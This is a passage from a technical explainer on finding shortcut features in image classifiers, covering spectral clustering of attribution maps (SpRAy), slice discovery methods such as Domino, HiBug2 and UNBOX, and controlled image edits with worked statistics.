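which is low when similar maps have similar numbers. Giving every map the same number costs nothing, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. Each further eigenvalue is the lowest cost of an assignment that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, giving each group its own number also costs nothing, and the second eigenvalue is 0 too.

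Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. Each map's total similarity to the others is 1.2, so L has 1.2 on its diagonal, −1 within pairs and −0.1 across them. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The eigenvector for 0.4 assigns ½ to each map in one pair and −½ to each map in the other, so only the four weak links across pairs contribute, each with 0.1 × 1². Eigenvectors that separate the maps within a pair have the larger eigenvalue of 2.2 because the strong link between those maps also contributes. The gaps between successive eigenvalues are 0.4, 1.8 and 0. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters, and the signs in the second eigenvector show which cluster each map belongs to.

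If maps from different pairs have similarity c, the eigenvalues are 0, 4c, 2 + 2c and 2 + 2c. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue only if c is below 1/3. At c = 0.5 the eigenvalues are 0, 2, 3 and 3, which suggests a single cluster, even though maps within a pair are still twice as similar as maps from different pairs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images. In the four-map example, normalising divides every eigenvalue by 1.2.

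### Why SpRAy clusters maps and not images

A small shortcut has little effect on how similar two photographs are, so clustering the photographs directly may not reveal it. Suppose a tag covers 4 of the 400 cells in a 20 by 20 grid. Two photographs of different scenes might differ in brightness by 0.3 in each of the other cells, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the tag changes its four cells by the maximum of 1, it accounts for only about 10% of the squared distance between the photographs.

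Suppose the classifier gives the tag half of a total relevance of 1 and spreads the rest evenly. In an image without the tag, it spreads all the relevance evenly. The tag's four cells then account for 99% of the squared distance between the two maps. Clustering the maps therefore groups images by the evidence behind the prediction rather than by general appearance, as clustering the photographs would.

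Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered a set of horse photographs and found one densely connected group, arranged by colour and composition. They found several well-separated groups when they instead clustered one classifier's attribution maps for the same photographs.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 everyday classes. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network, although people often cite this case as an example of a neural network's shortcut. A Fisher vector model describes small patches of an image by the directions of their edges, summarises the descriptions in a long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. This one processed the whole image, three strips and four quarters separately, so it could easily rely on anything that kept appearing in the same place.

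The eigenvalues for "horse" had clear gaps after the third and fourth values, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions
- a source tag in wide photographs

About a fifth of the horse images carried the tag, which came from an online picture collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits to individual images show that the tag can decide the answer, but they don't measure its average effect on the class.

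Removing the tag had little effect on a neural network trained for the same task. Comparing the two models' average precision on horses, a measure of how consistently a model ranks horse images above others, would not have revealed this difference, because the Fisher vector model scored 80.5% and the network 81.6%.

Researchers had already found the tag by inspecting maps manually, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut, but not that it can find a new one.

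The effect of hurdles was harder to interpret because images with hurdles also usually showed a horse in mid-jump, photographed from the front. Both models recognised horses better in these images. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, while the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher vector model used hurdles. They based this on the maps and did not test it by editing the hurdles out.

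SpRAy detects differences between images of a class, so it can miss a shortcut that a model uses for all of them. The maps may then form a single cluster, and the eigenvalues don't reveal the shortcut. For example, the Fisher vector model recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the image, and its maps even showed boats that hid the water as evidence against "boat". It did so for almost all boat images, so the clustering found only one or two weakly separated groups besides the main one. The average of all the maps is more useful here because it shows that the relevance is concentrated at the bottom of the image.

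### The padding around the aeroplanes

SpRAy found a new shortcut in the neural network, a CNN trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had shrunk each photograph and filled the rest of the square by repeating the photograph's border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes often have blue sky at the border, which made the added strips smooth and blue.

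Inspecting maps from all 20 classes by hand had revealed no problem. The eigenvalues for the "aeroplane" class then had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders. These maps showed that the padding there mattered. Someone who saw only the cluster's photographs, which all showed planes against blue sky, would probably have named it "planes in flight".

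To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways, by mirroring the content at the border, cropping, or filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane" on the aeroplane images. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. On images without aeroplanes, smooth padding in a suitable colour raised the score.

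Lapuschkin and colleagues also separated about 3,800 wide images, which need padding at the top and bottom, from about 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. Smooth padding raised the "aeroplane" score more in the wide images, which matches where the relevance lay in the maps. The evidence that padding affects the output is therefore much broader than the evidence for the horse tag, but it doesn't show that the network needs padding to recognise aeroplanes. Most of the relevance for this class lay on the planes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did not consider padding the network's main evidence.

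### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but doing so for ImageNet's thousand classes is impractical. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a score that ranks classes by how well their attribution maps separate into clusters. The method uses each map's values in the leading eigenvectors as its coordinates, then applies Fisher discriminant analysis to compare the distance between clusters with the spread within each one.

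In one dimension, the score is essentially the summed squared distances of the cluster centres from the overall mean, divided by the summed squared distances of the maps from their own cluster centres. Suppose one class has maps at 1.0 and 1.2 in one cluster and 3.0 and 3.2 in the other. Each centre is 1 away from the overall mean and each map is 0.1 away from its centre, so the ratio is 2 / 0.04 = 50. A class with maps at 1.0 and 2.0 in one cluster and 2.2 and 3.2 in the other has a ratio of only 0.72. Because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues compute a normalised version of the score for several clusterings and average the results. The analyst starts with the classes that have the highest averages.

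A high score marks a class as worth inspecting, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong, since a network might legitimately recognise some ships by their sails and others by their bows. A low score doesn't rule out a problem, because a class like "boat", where nearly every prediction rests on the same shortcut, could score low.

Anders and colleagues also explain why shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker plants in training images while changing their labels. An image with a backdoor usually comes from another class, so it stands out among the images that share its new label. A tagged horse photograph still shows a horse, so methods that search a class for odd images can miss it, even if its attribution map is distinctive.

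Once an analyst has identified a cluster, its members can serve as examples of the shortcut. Anders and colleagues use them to estimate a direction in the embedding that corresponds to the shortcut. They either remove that direction from every image's embedding or continue training with the shortcut added to images of other classes, so that it no longer predicts the label.

### Shortcuts that move around the image

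SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when a shortcut stays in one place. Suppose the tag from the earlier example is in the lower left corner of one image and the upper right corner of another. The maps of these two images differ strongly in eight cells, but each differs from the map of an untagged image in only four. The squared distance between the two tagged images' maps is therefore about twice the squared distance from either one to the untagged image's map. The algorithm would put the tagged images in different clusters or link both to untagged ones.

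The horse study had a mild version of this problem. The same source tag produced two clusters, one for upright and one for wide photographs. A person could easily see that the two belonged together, but a watermark that appeared at random positions might not form any cluster.

One solution is to compare which internal features contributed to the prediction, regardless of where they appeared in the image. Each grid of weights in a CNN's layer produces a set of responses called a channel. As LRP works backward from the prediction to the pixels, it assigns a relevance score to every position in every channel. Averaging the scores within each channel gives one number per channel. If the same channel responds to the tag in both corners, the two images get nearly the same numbers, so the clustering can group them.

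Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the channels easier to interpret. Delzer and Bender explain that it runs LRP but lets relevance pass only through chosen channels. The resulting map might show only the part of the prediction that went through a channel for mouths, or one for watermarks. This also helps when two features overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast, because an ordinary heatmap can't separate them. CRP relies on individual channels corresponding to features a person can recognise. Researchers find this more often in deep layers than in early ones, but training doesn't guarantee it.

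In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) describe each prediction by the relevance of the network's channels. They fit several groups to the predictions of a class and represent each group by a prototype, a training image near its centre. A user can then compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype to see which features contribute unusually much or little. This allows checks on individual predictions rather than a one-off audit of a dataset, but someone still has to inspect the prototypes because they can rest on shortcuts themselves.

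### Models trained without labels

Many current image models learn an embedding from unlabelled images or from images with captions, and developers later build classifiers on top of it. Such a model may have no class score for LRP to distribute, but LRP can distribute any number the model computes, including the similarity between two embeddings.

Suppose two images have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 0). If similarity is their dot product, it is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, all from the first position. If that position responds to printed logos, the logos in both images receive the relevance, even if one image shows a lorry and the other a bottle.

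Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, used explanations of this kind and found such effects to be widespread, both in models that learn embeddings and in models that detect anomalies. On medical and industrial images, performance fell when the data changed in plausible ways. The text logos and high-frequency noise that *Model Science* mentions are shortcuts of this type. They can do more harm than a shortcut in a single classifier, because every classifier built on the embedding may inherit them. Unlike the horse tag, which predicted a label, these shortcuts arose without labels, so they must come from the training objective and the images themselves.

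### Using clusters to label subgroups

Several methods for correcting a shortcut need to know which training images contain it. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can identify these images. They trained small CNNs (ResNet-18) on two-class tasks where a second property almost always predicted the class. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut held for 98% of each class, which left two rare groups of 10 images. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split on the second property, and the other had a single rare group of 10.

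The resulting networks scored well on ordinary validation data. On synthetic images of squares, the network for the symmetric version was 97.5% accurate in validation, where the shortcut still worked. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, its accuracy was 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

The table shows how well SpRAy identified the rare groups. The last column is calculated from the reported group sizes and accuracies.

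| Images | Shortcut | True size of rare groups | Images SpRAy placed there | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 10 | No usable clusters | – |
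| Tissue samples, symmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 and 10 | None usable and 11 | – and 8 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | 10 and 10, or 10 | No usable clusters | – |

Only the squares gave consistently accurate labels. Every face carried the watermark, and only its opacity varied, so the images did not divide cleanly into those with it and those without it. This may explain why the watermark labels were not consistently accurate, even though SpRAy became known for finding a tag.

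These figures are also better than an analyst could expect in practice. Delzer and Bender knew which property they had planted and searched many settings for clusters that matched it. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut would have found the same groups.

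Errors in SpRAy's labels made the corrections less effective. One method, RR-ClArC, retrains a network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut's direction in the embedding. On the smiling faces, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. On the follicles, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

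Label errors can't explain all of these differences. On the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with those labels and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender chose the final version of each corrected network by its accuracy on validation data that often contained only two images per rare group, so chance had a large influence on the choice.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent correction method, and it needed no group labels. It edits images to change the network's answer, then uses a teacher to check whether the class has really changed. It reached 79.6% on the symmetric faces and 94.5% on the symmetric squares. But the teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD extra information. Bender also helped develop the method.

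### Rare strategies, unclear gaps and unnamed clusters

The similarity graph can't isolate very small groups. In a class of 500 images, k is about 6. If only five images use a strategy, each can link to at most four others that use it, so at least two of its links must go to images that don't. The five can't form a separate group, however distinctive their maps are. A smaller k would allow it, but would also split large groups into fragments.

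SpRAy can also miss a rare strategy when it groups images by a more conspicuous, accidental feature. A few tissue samples from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and in the symmetric dataset they all happened to belong to the same class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. It grouped the blond and non-blond faces by background colour rather than gender. These clusters may reflect real, unplanned shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check that.

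The gap between eigenvalues can also disappear when clusters overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with points drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the standard deviation is 0.2, the curves don't overlap, and the first four eigenvalues are exactly 0. At 0.4, the gap after the fourth eigenvalue is still clear, but at 0.8 there is no distinct gap, even though the points still come from four sources. Shortcuts that vary by degree, such as in opacity or size, produce this kind of overlap.

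Noise in the maps blurs the groups further. Summing relevance over grid cells helps because positive and negative errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel, but a coarse grid also mixes a small tag's relevance with that of its surroundings. Maps that look clean don't necessarily cluster better. Delzer and Bender's maps for the faces were readable but gave poor clusters, while their rough maps for the squares gave excellent ones. They suggest that cluster quality depends on whether the maps are consistent within a group and different between groups.

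The layer the relevance scores came from had the largest effect. For the squares, the sixth layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the twelfth, while most of the other datasets needed one of the last layers. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect has to try several layers and may get different clusters from each.

Even when a cluster is clean, someone has to work out what its images have in common. That person may overlook a subtle property, or choose the wrong one of several that occur together, as with the hurdles and the jumping horses. The shared property is easier to identify when the maps are shown next to the photographs, and when the cluster is compared with images of the same class outside it. The person's interpretation is still a hypothesis until someone tests it by editing that feature in the images.

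## Clustering images by embedding and by error

SpRAy groups images by their attribution maps, whether or not the network classified them correctly. Slice discovery methods also use the model's errors to look for a slice, a subset of images that share a property and on which the model performs unusually badly. Misclassified images are easy to list but may have nothing in common, so the algorithm has to find images that resemble each other and also have a high error rate, usually without labels for the shared property.

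### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Slice discovery methods are easiest to judge when researchers already know which slice they should find. Sagawa and colleagues created such a dataset, Waterbirds, in 2019 by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and a network can use the background as a shortcut. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that uses only the background can classify 95% of the training images correctly.

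Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a network that misclassifies 40% of them loses only about half a percentage point of average accuracy on a test set with the same mix. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for ordinary training.

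### Three ways to find where errors concentrate

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from the embeddings of CLIP, a model that gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. They fit a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several groups. Each group Sⱼ has a weight, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, and its own probabilities for the true label and for the tested network's answer. The fit maximises

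Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the network's answer. The first two factors alone would group images by appearance. The other two pull together images with the same label and the same mistake, and γ sets how strongly. Domino then keeps the groups in which labels and answers differ most.

Suppose two groups have equal weight and contain only waterbirds, and the network misclassifies 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. It then misclassifies a new waterbird whose embedding is 100 times as likely in the first group as in the second. The clustering model assigns this bird to the second group with a probability of 7% when γ is 1 and 77% when γ is 3. A high γ therefore risks grouping errors that don't look alike, while a γ near 0 gives groups of similar-looking images that may have ordinary error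 rates.

Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searches the final-layer embeddings of the tested network for a region of a given minimum size where the network's average loss is highest. The network embeds the images in such a region close together, but a person still has to work out what they have in common, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025). The network may also have discarded the distinction that matters. For example, if it embeds waterbirds on land among the landbirds, a region around them will include many landbirds that it classifies correctly, which lowers the region's average loss.

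Jain and colleagues (2022) look for a direction in embedding space instead of a region. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the tested network's correct answers from its errors. The further an image lies in the direction of the errors, the more likely the network is to fail on it. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so the same direction can be used to rank captions and find one that describes the errors.

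A single direction in embedding space can combine unrelated causes of error. Suppose a network fails on waterbirds on land, with embedding (1, 0), and on waterbirds in fog, with embedding (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) gives each a score of 1, but a waterbird on land in fog scores 2. The highest-ranked images then suggest that the network fails only when both conditions are present, although either is enough.

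### Tagging images before grouping them

All three methods find the group first and describe it afterwards. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) object that an embedding such as CLIP's mixes many properties, so its clusters may not match any property relevant to the task. They cite earlier work in which automatic descriptions included "a photo of setup by banana". Their system tags every image and then groups images by their tags, so each group has a description from the start.

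HiBug2 prompts a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It prompts the model to describe how pairs of images differ and to name attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The model then gives every image one tag per attribute, such as "white" for colour.

The search is difficult because there are so many combinations of tags. Ten attributes with four tags each give 7,680 combinations of three tags, and 72 attributes give about 3.8 million. HiBug2 drops any combination with fewer than ten images. It can also skip every longer combination that contains the dropped one, because adding a tag never increases the number of matching images. It can't use accuracy to skip combinations in the same way, because accuracy can rise or fall when a tag is added. For combinations of four tags, the search ran about 510 times faster than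 trying every combination.

Chen and colleagues count a combination as a slice if the model's accuracy on it is more than 0.2 below its overall accuracy. On photographs of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086 slices for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. One of the ResNet-18's slices consisted of white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the model tended to confuse with polar bears.

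They also used the slices to choose 500 extra training images, which raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data, and the other 2.2 percentage points came from using the slices.

Gannamaneni and colleagues let safety experts choose the attributes in advance. For pedestrian detection, these might include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP tags the images with these attributes, and a search algorithm called SliceLine ranks combinations of them by error rate and by how much data they cover. This shows what new data to collect, but the search can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute the experts didn't list.

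Wrong tags blur the results. CLIP tagged portraits of faces well in earlier work, but it did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who may be distant, badly lit or partly hidden. If p is the share of tagged images that really have the property, and q is the share of untagged images that really lack it, the true error rate for images with the property is

[ q × (error rate of tagged images) − (1 − p) × (error rate of untagged images) ] / (p + q − 1).

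Suppose the network fails on 40% of hidden pedestrians and 10% of visible ones, and that p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The observed error rates are then 34% for pedestrians tagged as hidden and 13% for the rest. The formula gives (0.9 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.13) / 0.7 = 0.40, which is the true failure rate on hidden pedestrians.

The formula assumes that the tested network is no more likely to fail on an image that CLIP has tagged wrongly than on one it has tagged correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. Poor light, for example, could cause errors in both models. They derived extra terms for such cases, but estimating those terms takes extensive human effort.

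### Grouping an object detector's mistakes

An object detector draws boxes around objects, so one image can contain several correct detections and several mistakes. A single embedding of the whole image can't separate them. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each box together with an area twice its size, to capture the surroundings. It reduces these embeddings to ten dimensions and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas into clusters and leaves out isolated points. It clusters only the mistakes, meaning false alarms and missed objects, then adds nearby correct detections to calculate precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of objects the detector finds).

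VISLIX found 13 slices for a car detector, including airport scenes and scenes with motorcycles. Precision was only 0.12 in the motorcycle slice. Language models then wrote an explanation for each mistake and summarised the explanations for each slice.

Six engineers who work on driver assistance tried the system. One noticed a dense group of mistakes involving people and horses that HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, hadn't marked as a cluster. He selected it by hand, and its precision was 0.32. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but its other settings determine which groups it marks.

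Another engineer suspected that snow was a problem and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had 5 false alarms, 8 missed cars, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, from which it can be calculated that there were only 3 correct detections. With so few cases, a slightly different rule for which correct detections count as nearby could change the precision and recall considerably.

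Training the person detector further gave stronger evidence that slices can be useful. Yan and colleagues selected training images that resembled eight slices and trained the detector on them for one more round. Its mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall, rose from 0.754 to about 0.785. When they instead trained it for an extra round on the original training set, the score fell to 0.727, so additional training alone can't explain the improvement.

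### Searching with generated images

UNBOX works without a collection of images or a list of errors. One language model suggests how to change a short description, another rewrites it, and an image generator turns the result into a picture. The classifier being tested then returns its probability for the chosen class. The loop repeats, guided by whether that probability rose or fell and how far it remains from the target.

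Carnemolla and colleagues looked for shortcuts in Waterbirds, starting from the prompt "a picture of a bird". A captioning model listed five visual properties of each generated picture that got a high probability. The most frequent properties included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

UNBOX tested these descriptions by using CLIP to find training images that matched the description of the opposite class. It then retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the error of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for DRO with the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.0%. UNBOX found the descriptions from output probabilities alone, but correcting the classifier still required the training images.

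The 88.6% result shows that the descriptions were good enough to correct much of the problem, but it is only a rough measure of their quality. Two other methods that infer the groups, LADDER and B2T, reached 92.4% and 90.7%, both higher than DRO reached with the true labels. A difference of two or three percentage points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one described the shortcut better.

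UNBOX is also limited to features that language can express. Many ImageNet photographs in the class "howler monkey" show dense foliage with subtle textures, and UNBOX often failed on this class because changing the words hardly affected the probability. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a single class would take more than four hours at the limit of 1,000 steps.

### Stability and the number of groups

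If a group reflects something real about a task and its data, a similar group should appear when someone repeats the analysis with a newly trained network. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, measured this for a method that looks for several forms of one known shortcut. Like SpRAy, it groups attribution maps, but it compares three networks:

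- the network under audit
- a network trained for the same task on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label
- a network trained to predict the shortcut itself, such as the background in Waterbirds

For each image, the method divides the three maps into the same grid and ranks the cells in each. It measures how well the audited network's ranking agrees with the shortcut network's, after using regression to remove what the balanced network's ranking explains. It then maps how much each cell contributes to that agreement, and makes a second map in the same way for agreement with the balanced network. The method joins these two contribution maps and sorts the images into eight groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an image belong partly to several groups.

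Achara and colleagues formed the groups on half of the test images and calculated each group's error rate. They used these rates to select the 20% of images in the other half that they predicted were riskiest. The table shows the share of all errors in that half that fell within the selection, and the share of selected images that two independently trained networks had in common. Random selection would give 20% for both.

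| Dataset and shortcut | Errors found, ViT | Images in common, ViT | Errors found, ResNet | Images in common, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: gender | 63.5% | 40.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Chest X-rays: sex | 57.1% | 52.6% | 40.2% | 38.8% |
| Waterbirds: background | 48.1% | 28.8% | 73.8% | 47.5% |
| Tissue samples: hospital | 43.4% | 31.8% | 46.2% | 31.1% |
| Skin lesions: image source | 40.2% | 38.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% |

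The groups clearly concentrate errors, but for the ResNet on skin lesions, the selected images overlapped little more than two random selections would. Some variation is expected because two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so an analyst should be cautious about applying one network's groups to another. The Waterbirds figures are not comparable with the UNBOX results because they come from a new version of the dataset, in which the background matches the bird in 98% of the training images.

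Average maps were much more stable. When Achara and colleagues kept the audited network and retrained one of the other two, the average maps of matching groups had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the maps have the same pattern.

Using more than eight groups found about as many errors but gave a person more to inspect. The paper doesn't claim that eight is the true number of shortcuts. In nine of the ten cases in the table, a simpler score, which measures how poorly the audited network's map agrees with the balanced network's, found more errors than the groups did. The main reason to form groups is to learn what the risky images have in common, which that score doesn't show.

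### Finding and testing a slice on the same images

A search through thousands of combinations will find some with low accuracy by chance. Suppose a network is 80% accurate on every kind of image, so there are no real slices. A random set of ten images has a 3.3% chance of containing five or more errors, which would put the set's accuracy more than 0.2 below the average. Among 10,000 such sets, about 330 would look like slices. With 100 images per set, almost none would.

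HiBug2's slices can contain as few as ten images, so many of the 1,086 it found for the ResNet-18 may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues note that results for larger groups are more likely to hold for new images. The safest remedy is to search for slices in one set of images and calculate their error rates on another, as Achara and colleagues did for their table.

Their examples show why the second set matters. Out of eight groups, they chose to show the two whose ten most typical images had the highest error rates. In one group of faces, the network got nine of the ten wrong. That is far too many to be luck, but choosing the worst groups exaggerates the error rate of a typical one.

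Using the same images to name a cluster and to check the name creates a similar problem. If a person looks at ten errors, decides that they show "birds in front of trees" and then counts the trees in those ten images, the name will seem right. A fairer check is to collect new images that match the name, including ones the network classifies correctly, and compare their error rate with that of similar images without trees.

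Separate sets of images can still share content. Waterbirds has few distinct cut-out waterbirds, and in the version that Achara and colleagues built, some appear in more than one set. A network might recognise a particular bird from training, which would make the held-out images easier to classify than new ones.

### How often slices make sense to people

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings in which they knew the correct slice, covering photographs, medical images and medical time series. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35%. Real audits may be harder, because a network can have several weaknesses at once and nobody knows how many to expect.

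In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to interpret 40 slices from two algorithms. The slices helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but people struggled to form correct hypotheses from them. Yan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that experts' explanations can be inconsistent or biased.

Language models make the descriptions more fluent, but not necessarily more accurate. For one slice of images, VISLIX generated the explanation that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog, or that the towels and pillows hid the rest. Most explanations of the individual mistakes were sound, so the faulty explanation probably arose when the language model summarised them.

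### Hard images, borrowed embeddings and missing errors

A model may fail on a slice for a reason the slice's description leaves out, even when the slice is coherent and the description is correct. VISLIX attributed one group of false alarms by a chair detector to fabric, spheres and shiny surfaces, but the detections were also very small. Their size could have caused the mistakes even if the detector did not rely on texture.

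Comparing several models can help show whether errors come from difficult images or from a fault in one network. Chen and colleagues took the worst tenth of the slices for each of four object detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, for example when objects are small or partly hidden. The overlap was only 31% for the three bear classifiers, which they take as a sign that problems in the data mattered more. But those classifiers differed greatly in design and training, which could also lower the overlap. Models trained on similar data can share a shortcut, so a high overlap doesn't rule one out.

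If the embedding comes from another model, such as CLIP, it may separate photographs of birds by season even if the tested network ignores the season. If more of the winter photographs are blurred, the winter cluster will have a high error rate, and an analyst may blame the snow instead of the blur. CLIP may also place two images close together although the tested network treats them differently, for example because of faint noise. The network's own embedding avoids both problems, but as with Spotlight, it may have merged the images that the analyst needs to separate.

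The most serious gap in clustering by error is that it can miss a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Suppose the test images include 200 waterbirds with the same mix of backgrounds as the original training set, so that about ten are on land. A network that uses only the background gets all ten wrong. HiBug2 could barely find them with the single tag "land", but adding any tag that excludes even one would take the group below the minimum size. If all 200 waterbirds were on water, the network would make no errors on them, so there would be no errors to cluster.

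The copyright tag on the horse photographs helped the classifier on every test image that had it, so any errors would have been mostly on horse photographs without a tag. A slice discovery method might have grouped those photographs together, but the analyst would still have had to notice that none of them had a tag.

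## Editing images to test a suspected feature

A cluster or slice can suggest that a network relies on a feature, but the images in it usually share other properties too. To isolate the feature, an analyst has to change it in individual images and leave everything else unchanged.

### Turning a hypothesis into an experiment

Suppose a cluster of horse photographs suggests that a classifier relies on a tag in the lower left corner. The analyst can test this as follows:

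1. State the feature and the expected result: removing the tag should lower the probability of "horse", and adding it to other photographs should raise it.
2. Collect fresh images that played no part in forming the cluster.
3. Remove the tag from horse photographs that have it.
4. Add the tag to photographs of another class that lack it.
5. Make a control edit to a copy of every image.
6. Compare the versions of each image with one another, not with other images.
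7. Report the average effect and a confidence interval.

Removing the tag measures how much the output depends on it when the rest of the photograph is unchanged. A small effect doesn't rule out reliance on the tag, because a clearly visible horse may keep the probability high by itself. Inserting the tag tests whether it can shift the output when there is no horse. This test can also miss reliance, because the network may respond to the tag only in combination with grass. Adding the tag to a street scene would then have no effect, although removing it from a photograph of a meadow would lower the probability. The PASCAL VOC study made both edits, but only on individual photographs.

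Suppose removing the tag lowers the average probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.40, and an equal-sized edit elsewhere in the image lowers it to 0.85. Editing itself then accounts for 0.05 of the drop, so the net effect of the tag is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

For insertion, the analyst makes two versions of each of 200 car photographs. One has the tag, and the other has a scrambled tag with the same pixels in random order. The network answers "horse" for 60 photographs with the tag and 4 with the scrambled tag:

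| | "Horse" with scrambled tag | Another answer with scrambled tag |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" with tag | 2 | 58 |
| Another answer with tag | 2 | 138 |

Only the photographs whose two versions get different answers contribute to the difference, which is (58 − 2) / 200, or 28 percentage points. With b = 58, c = 2 and n = 200, its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 15.7) / 200 = 0.033.

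The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 21 to 35 points.

Comparing each image with its own edited version makes little difference here, because the scrambled tag changes so few answers. This pairing matters more when measuring probabilities. Suppose the probability of "horse" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs, both before and after the edit, but the change in each photograph's probability has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With 50 photographs, the standard error of the average change is 0.014. Comparing 50 edited photographs with 50 different unedited ones would give a standard error of 0.04, almost three times as large.

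The interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling images, and it is too narrow if the images aren't independent, as with ten frames from one video. It also doesn't account for a poorly chosen control edit. If the network responds to the tag's colours and not its lettering, the scrambled tag will have much the same effect as the real one, and subtracting that effect will hide the network's reliance on the tag. A second control, such as a plain grey patch, would reveal this.

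### Swapping backgrounds

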